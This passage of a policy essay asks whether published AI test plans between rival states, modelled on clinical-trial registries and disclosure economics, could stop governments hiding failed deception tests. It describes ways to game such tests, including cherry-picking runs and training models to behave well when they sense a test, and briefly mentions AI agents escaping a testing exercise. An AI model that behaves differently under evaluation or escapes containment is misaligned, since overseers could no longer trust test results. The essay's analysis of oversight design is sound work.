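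The formula would give these same figures if the reader put q at 0.41 or 0.64. Registration can remove the doubt about whether a test took place, but careless reporting creates just as much doubt about why the result is missing. A registry therefore lets readers infer a bad result from silence only if sponsors with good results nearly always report them on time.

Companies were more likely than other sponsors to meet the American deadline, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. An overdue result from a company is therefore more suspicious than one from a university, where lateness is more common. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with only 31% reported on time as the government's own law required. The pattern was similar in France, where registries held results within three years for 69% of the private-sector trials completed in 2021 but only 21% of the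 public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. DeVito and colleagues had earlier found that 36% lacked results, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the FDA did not say which years its figure covers.

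Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* reports that, of the first 234 trials due to post results in the EU's new registry, 116 had results on time, 20 had them late and 98 had no substantive results. His team also found that sponsors had posted 47 documents as results without the data for a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. Nobody had checked what the files contained. If a registry sets a deadline but no required form, sponsors can therefore meet it with an almost empty document.

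A result missing from a registry may still exist elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had summary results in the registry, but 81% had results somewhere, usually in a journal article, within five years. A reader who checked only the registry would have counted many published results as hidden.

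A legal duty to report seems to help. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about 90% of the due trials that thirty leading British universities had listed on the registry had no results there. The study identified only four that the American law covered. The 90% figure is much higher than the 36% missing among trials under the law, but British universities may have had less reason to use an American registry, even for results they had published elsewhere.

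Regulators hardly ever punish anyone for breaching the duty. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement listed eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent letters to two more companies in October 2026. When campaigners petitioned the agency to impose fines, it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. EU regulators, replying to Health Action International in the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), promised reminders, better monitoring and regular public counts of trials with results, and left further measures to the member states.

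Sometimes a result is missing because the study is unfinished. The FDA often approves a product on condition that the company studies it further. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found many of these studies behind schedule or overdue. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026), from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes research which found that companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and had published most of the results. Both findings can be true if companies finish most of the studies, but late.

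### Which of these conditions exist between states

Registration worked as well as it did partly because drug researchers depend on other people, such as journal editors, who could require it without waiting for a law. The editors' rule changed what most researchers did, even though the editors have not enforced it strictly. Turner and colleagues note that many journals still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all, and in the California study researchers had registered only 64% of trials in advance.

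A government can announce a good test result on its own website without an editor's approval, whether or not it listed the test beforehand. Its rival may not fully trust the result, but that matters less if the government mainly wants to impress its own voters.

The FDA also receives the plan of each drug trial before the trial starts and the results before it approves the drug, so a company that wants approval can't easily hide a failed trial from the agency or change a trial's main measure unnoticed. Among agreements between states, START I came closest to this arrangement, because it required each side to hand over its recordings of missile flight tests. No outside body is known to hold the complete results of rival states' AI tests.

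A trial also needs patients. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of about 440 participants, and the sponsors had to find them, tell them about the trial and treat them at clinics. A company would struggle to keep a late-stage trial secret, even if it left the trial out of the registry, because so many people know about it. But a government can test an AI model for deception without recruiting any participants.

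Fines seem to have contributed less. Sponsors reported most of their results to the American registry even though the FDA was not fining those who didn't. This is mildly encouraging for states, which nobody can fine, though the threat of a fine may have persuaded some sponsors. American campaigners and courts could also put pressure on the regulator. In February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to report to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, but a foreign government waiting for a rival's test results has no such court to turn to.

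A rival state can check test reports against published plans more easily than a doctor can. Comparing a single trial report with its registry entry can take up to seven hours, which few doctors have, so most depend on volunteers. The FDA was not publicly tracking compliance with the law, so a group at Oxford University set up the Bennett Institute's website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* to do so. An intelligence staff that cared about a rival's tests would do this work routinely. If it found that a promised result was missing or that the main measure had changed, it could revise its estimate without persuading a journal to print a correction.

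## Whether published AI test plans would work between rival states

Drug registries made failures harder to hide, even though hardly anyone enforced their rules. A government could try something similar with AI by publishing a test plan. Suppose the government in the opening example had announced in January that it would test its new model for deception and publish a pass or a fail by June 30. A rival that saw no result on July 1 could rule out the possibility that the government hadn't thought of running the test.

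### What listing a test changes

A state that lists a test announces that it plans to run it, so the listing should raise q for that test toward 1, but not all the way, because states don't always carry out their plans. Let k be the probability the rival assigns to the state having run a listed test and being free to publish a pass on time. The earlier formula for the likelihood ratio of silence then applies to a missing result, with k in place of q.

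Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. With no plan and q at 0.5, silence raises that estimate to 30%. If the plan brings k to 0.95, a missed due date raises the estimate from 20% to 61%, close to the 69% that would follow a published fail.

Listing a test in a published plan has much less effect on how a rival interprets a good result. If the state runs the test once and passes, the rival's belief falls to 3% whether or not the test was listed. A state that lists a test therefore takes a risk, because if the developer withdraws access or the testers fall behind, the rival will suspect a bad result, even if no treaty penalizes missing reports. A cautious government would list only the tests it was sure to finish.

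A series of plans would also give the rival a record of how many results were missing, but the rival would still have to guess why. If 20% of models are dangerous, models pass the imperfect test 74% of the time. A state that published passes for 60% of its listed tests, and nothing for the rest, would have a k of about 0.81. But the same record could come from a state that ran every listed test on a worse set of models, 38% of them dangerous.

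### Pilots and cancellations

A state can pilot a test in secret before it publishes its plan, then list the test only if the model passes. Suppose it pilots half of the tests it might list and leaves out the rest, along with any the model fails. A deception test is then missing from the plan 95% of the time if the model is dangerous and 55% of the time if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 1.7, the same as for silence with q at 0.5, so a rival learns as much from a test missing from the plan as it would from a missing result without a plan.

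The rival could interpret an omission better if it knew what an honest plan normally contains. If states listed every test they had not piloted, only a failed pilot could keep a test off the plan, and an omission would raise the rival's belief to 69%. This supports requiring every plan to address a standard list of hazards, even if the entry is only "no test planned".

A rival can still learn from a published pass if the state piloted only one test for each hazard. If the official run repeats the pilot, the rival can count the two together as one pass. The pass is weaker evidence if the state pilots ten deception tests and lists one that the model passed. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it will pass at least one of the ten 65% of the time.

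A ban on pilot runs would be hard to defend, since testers need them to find faulty questions and to check that a test is neither trivial nor impossible. Testers could do most of this on an older model, which would reveal less about the new one.

A cruder way to hide a fail is to cancel the test. The state runs a listed test, sees a fail, and announces that it has dropped the test because of cost or secrecy. Some cancellations will be genuine, which makes the false ones harder to spot. If honest states cancel 10% of their listed tests, k can be at most 0.9, and a cancellation raises the rival's belief to 54%. If they cancel 30%, it rises only to 39%. The rival should treat a cancellation as at least as suspicious as a missed date. Otherwise, every state with a fail would cancel.

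A rival can identify some innocent cancellations by their timing. A state that cancels a test before receiving the model has no result to hide, as with AISI's announced pause in cyber testing. A plan could therefore set a cancellation deadline that falls before testing starts, and treat any later cancellation as a missing result.

### The best of 27 runs

Many AI tests give different results from run to run, because a model's output is partly random and small changes in the instructions can alter its behavior. A state can exploit this by running a listed test repeatedly and reporting the best run. The table assumes independent runs, each with a 10% chance that a dangerous model looks clean and a 90% chance that a safe one does.

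| Runs | Chance that a dangerous model looks clean at least once | Weight of a clean report | Belief in danger after a clean report, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 3% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.7 | 6% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 27 | 94% | 1.06 | 19% |

The weight of a clean report is how many times more likely it is to come from a safe model than from a dangerous one. After 27 runs the weight is about 1.06, so the report is almost no evidence that the model is safe. The state has still kept every promise in its plan, since it ran the listed test and published a true result on time.

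The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study in which Singh and colleagues identified 27 private model variants that Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. Singh and colleagues objected that some developers could test many variants in private and publish only the scores they liked.

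The comparison is limited because Meta's 27 entries were different versions of a model, so the best-scoring one may really have been better. Choosing the best of 27 runs on one model can only select for luck. Runs on one model are also rarely independent. If the model's answers hardly vary, the 27th run will repeat the first, and a clean report keeps most of its value as evidence. So 94% is close to the worst case, and the true figure depends on how much the results vary from run to run, which the rival usually won't know.

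A rival is likely to trust a report of the best run too much, as readers did in the urn experiment by Farina and colleagues, because no result appears to be missing that would make the rival suspicious.

### When open testing leaves the rival worse informed

A published plan makes testing more visible, but several economic models imply that this can leave a rival who reads it with less information. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who chooses a test and then decides whether to disclose the result. As in Dye's model, the test may produce no result the seller can show. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller discloses the result.

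On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, suppose one test gives a usable result half the time and a more reliable test gives one 90% of the time. If the rival expects the less reliable test, its estimate after silence is 0.41. The state could secretly switch to the reliable test, publish good results more often, and still get 0.41 whenever it said nothing. The rival's estimate of the state's model would then average 0.57, when the true average is 0.5. A rival that understands this expects the reliable test from the start and lowers its estimate after silence to 0.24. Its average estimate then falls back to 0.5, and it sees more results than it otherwise would.

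Under the general rule, which DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle, a seller whose choice of test is hidden ends up with the test that leads buyers to place the lowest value on a seller that reports no result. Such tests tend to be more accurate and reliable. If buyers can see the choice, the seller gets 0.5 on average whatever test it takes, so it has no reason to prefer a good test and, if testing costs anything, would rather not test at all.

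In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model (*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, 2022), better evidence costs more to collect, and the reader is never worse off when the sender collects it in secret. The sender would like to promise to learn nothing, because it can't gain on average from what it finds. It can keep that promise if the reader can see what it investigates, but in secret it will look for something good to show.

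Both results depend on the sender testing only to impress the reader. Governments also test models to fix them, decide whether to buy them, or defend against them, so having to publish a plan would probably not stop them from testing. But a government that wants to know whether its model deceives people, and doesn't want to be obliged to share the answer, can run the test without listing it in the plan. I think governments would be more likely to leave tests out of their plans than to run fewer tests.

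Herresthal shows that openness can also backfire when the two sides share an interest in safety. Suppose an agreement lets a state's rival force the withdrawal of any model the rival considers more than 25% likely to be dangerous. The state has a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous. It would withdraw the model voluntarily only if that chance rose above 50%, because it considers keeping a dangerous model as bad as losing a safe one.

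The state could run one more test. It would prove half of safe models safe and 30% of dangerous models dangerous, and would otherwise be inconclusive. An inconclusive result would slightly raise the chance that the model is dangerous, to 26%.

If the rival can see the test, the state won't run it, because the state would have a 6% chance of catching a dangerous model but a 54% chance of finding nothing and having to withdraw a model that is probably safe. The rival's estimate that the model is dangerous therefore stays at 20%. If the state can test in secret, it runs the test, withdraws the model if the test proves danger, and otherwise says nothing. The rival can then infer from silence that the test found no proof of danger, and its estimate falls to 15%. Both sides are better off than under open testing.

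Secrecy can help both states when their standards are far apart. When their standards are close, the state would run the test openly anyway, and secrecy only lets it hide results the rival would have acted on. Herresthal therefore predicts that registries of test plans improve decisions when the conflict of interest is small and harm everyone when it is large. She adds that secrecy loses its benefit if the tester doesn't care whether the product is safe. Rival states plausibly share an interest in preventing models from deceiving people, since a state's own officials would be among those its model deceived, but they are less likely to agree on limiting hacking ability, because a state may want a model that is good at it.

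Herresthal also considers a compromise in which the reader sees the findings only some of the time, at random. In the example, the rival could inspect up to 23% of such tests without deterring the state from running them. An inspection harms the state only when the test finds nothing. If the rival inspected every test, the state would lose a safe model in 40 cases out of 100 and be rid of a dangerous one in 14, a net loss of 26. Inspecting 23% of tests would reduce that loss to about 6, which is offset by the 6 dangerous models that testing catches. Random inspection is easier to imagine between a company and its regulator than between Washington and Beijing, but it would disclose less than a plan that promised every result.

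### A public test followed by secret ones

Dai and colleagues model the situation closest to that of a state with a test plan. In their model, a sender first runs a public experiment and reports the outcome. It can then run more experiments in private and disclose only the ones it likes, and the reader doesn't know how many it can run. They had in mind drug companies, which register some trials and run others later.

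Their main example carries over to a very suspicious rival that gives a model only a 20% chance of being safe. The rival will cooperate fully if that chance reaches two-thirds, partly if it reaches one-third, and otherwise not at all. If secret tests were impossible, the state would do best to list a lenient test that every safe model and half of the dangerous ones pass. A pass would raise the rival's estimate to exactly one-third, which is enough for partial cooperation.

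This plan fails if the state can secretly run tests it didn't list. After the lenient pass, the state could privately run a perfect test and publish the result only if it proved the model safe, which would win full cooperation. If the state publishes only the lenient pass, the rival can't tell whether there was no second test or the model failed it. If the rival thinks it equally likely that the state did or didn't run the second test, its estimate of the chance that the model is safe drops from 33% back to 20%, and cooperation ends even if the state never ran that test.

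A stricter plan still works. If only one dangerous model in eight can pass the listed test, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe to two-thirds, which is enough for full cooperation. The state then gains nothing from further tests, so the rival has no reason to wonder about them. Dai and colleagues prove that in settings like this one the sender, here the state, can do as well as if it could commit to running no secret tests. This holds whatever the rival believes about the state's capacity for testing, provided that no result of the public test leaves the state wanting to prove more. However, the state would pass the stricter test only 30% of the time, compared with 60% for the lenient one.

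Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his example, a professor who wants a raise can secretly collect more evidence about his research. The dean isn't convinced by evidence that bad research would produce three times in eight, because the professor might have gone on to collect more and hidden it, but she is convinced by evidence that bad research would produce only one time in 16.

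Nobody knows how to stop a state from running unlisted tests, but a rival may not need to if the listed test is hard enough. Such a test is hard to find. Adding harder questions can make a chemistry test stricter, but it is much less clear how to build a deception test that only one dangerous model in eight would pass, or how anyone would establish that figure.

A state left to choose its own test would not choose the strict one. DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers who design their own pass/fail tests make them too easy. On the scale from 0 to 1, with q at 0.5, the state would set the pass mark at 0.41, while the rival's estimates would be most accurate with a mark of about 0.62. Shishkin (2022), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, finds that as testing becomes more reliable, the pass mark moves in opposite directions depending on whether the reader can see the choice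 of test. Escudé shows that, when the sender can learn as much as it likes for free, the reader does best if only conclusive good news counts as proof, because the sender then has to learn the whole truth to get any credit.

The possibility of secret testing can even help a rival by pushing the testing state to disclose more. Dai and colleagues show that if there is no upper limit on how many extra tests the sender might be able to run, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything in its public test. If it revealed less, the receiver would assume that it had another result and that the result was bad. AI tests are easy to repeat, so they come close to meeting this condition. But this equilibrium also requires a public test that can settle the question, and it is only one of several possible.

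### Five repairs

A state could commit to its test plan before it trains the model, which would prevent it from piloting tests on that model first. But it could still pilot them on the model's predecessor, and if the two models behave alike, the results would give it a good idea of which tests to leave out. The rival would also need to know when training began, and that date is partly a matter of definition because developers often build a new model by training an old one further. An early plan also wouldn't stop the state from running unlisted tests once the model exists.

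The rival could nominate the tests. The state being tested then couldn't leave out a hazard or pick an easy test, and k would depend only on whether it does what it agreed to do. But the rival's choices would reveal what it fears and perhaps what it already knows. For much the same reason, American officials refused to tell the Soviet Union which missile signals they couldn't pick up. A rival might also nominate hacking tests mainly to learn about the other side's weapons.

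Drawing tests by lot would reduce both problems. Suppose the two states agree on 50 tests and draw some of them after the developer has finished the model. A model that would fail ten of the 50 would still pass every test drawn 31% of the time if they draw five, and 8% of the time if they draw ten. If the state chose the tests itself, it could always pick from the 40 the model passes. A draw determines which test results the state owes its rival, but it can't prevent the state from running other tests.

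Publishing run counts addresses the best-of-27 problem, because three clean runs don't help a state that has to report running the test 27 times. Repeated runs then help distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, since under the table's assumptions a safe model would look clean in about 24 of 27 runs and a dangerous one in about three. But the state itself reports the count, and a state willing to hide 26 runs may also be willing to claim it ran only one. The count also leaves out any tests the state didn't list.

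Cryptographic commitments could make plans and counts harder to change afterward. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even a comma gives a completely different hash, and with a well-designed function there is no practical way to find a second document with the same hash. The state writes its plan, adds random characters so that the rival can't identify the plan by guessing, and publishes only the hash. When the results are due, it publishes the plan with the random characters. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the plan existed on the earlier date and has not changed.

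Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a test plan lets a state commit to the plan without revealing it, but doesn't prove that the state had only one plan. Ten possible tests can make 1,024 different lists. A state could easily publish a fingerprint for each list, wait for the results, and then reveal the list that contains only the tests its model passed. The states would therefore need a shared register that accepts only one fingerprint per model.

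A state could commit to its test log in the same way. If each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, the state can't remove or rewrite an entry in the middle without breaking every later link. But it can still stop publishing just before a bad result. Lou analyzes this kind of record, in which the sender chooses a point and must disclose everything up to it. To make an early stop visible, the state could publish a fingerprint and the number of entries so far every week, even when it ran no tests.

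Even a perfect log proves only that the listed tests were run. A state can copy the model to another computer, run the deception test there, and leave it out of the log. To rule out unlisted tests, the rival would need to account for every computer able to run the model, and no state knows that much about another's computing.

These repairs would work best together. If the rival helps choose strict tests, the state runs those drawn by lot, and a shared register holds the plan and the run counts, the state has few ways left to mislead its rival about a listed hazard. The rival would still have to estimate q for any hazard that nobody thought to list.

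### Do plans help developers train to the test?

Publishing the tests in advance lets a developer train its model to do well on them without making it any safer. Suppose this raises the chance that a dangerous model passes from 10% to 50%. A published pass then lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to only 12%, instead of to 3%.

A missing result loses less of its value. With k at 0.95, it would still raise the rival's belief to 48%, compared with 61% for the untrained model. A model that can't pass even a test its state prepared it for is unusually bad, and that partly makes up for the fails that training has turned into passes. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to distrust published passes than to oppose publishing plans.

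A plan can also name the hazard, the method, the number of runs, the pass mark and the due date while the testers keep the questions secret. China's standard lists its 31 risks and its pass marks but leaves each tester to build the question bank. The rival would want assurance that the secret questions were hard enough, so the state could publish a digital fingerprint of the question bank with the plan and release the questions after the test. It would then need new questions for the next model, which is expensive, though probably no more so than replacing benchmarks that have become too easy.

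Keeping the questions secret gives less protection in tests of a model's own conduct, because a developer that knows only that a deception test is coming can still train the model to behave well whenever its situation looks like a test. Keeping the whole plan secret until the results are due would help a little, but a competent developer would expect a deception test anyway. Testers do want developers to prepare in some ways. If a developer builds better safeguards because the plan lists a safeguards test, the plan has done some good before anyone runs the test.

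### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

The United States and China opened a new series of talks about AI risks in autumn 2026. After a weekend of talks in New York in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He also spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). By the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two governments had agreed on a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and on a channel for incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

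*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, previewing Trump's trip to Shenzhen on November 10, expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the dialogue has come to discussing test plans, but it is still some way off because best practices are methods. A Chinese official who learned how Americans test for deception could raise q somewhat, since a government that has worked out a method probably uses it, but would not learn which models the Americans had tested or when to expect a result.

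A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. If the channel works, each side may hear about some accidents during tests, such as the escape of AI agents from AISI's exercise in July, but it would not hear about a test that went badly if the effects stayed inside the laboratory.

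Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump spoke against global rules for AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The main AI agreement Bessent announced afterward was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no exchange of test lists and no separate round of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the two sides have started to compare testing methods.

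Publishing a list of tests would be a large step for either government. The Trump administration has refused to release even its testing framework to Americans who sued for it. A smaller step would be to give notice that a test for a named hazard will take place, without promising to publish the result, just as the 1988 agreement requires advance notice of missile launches. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
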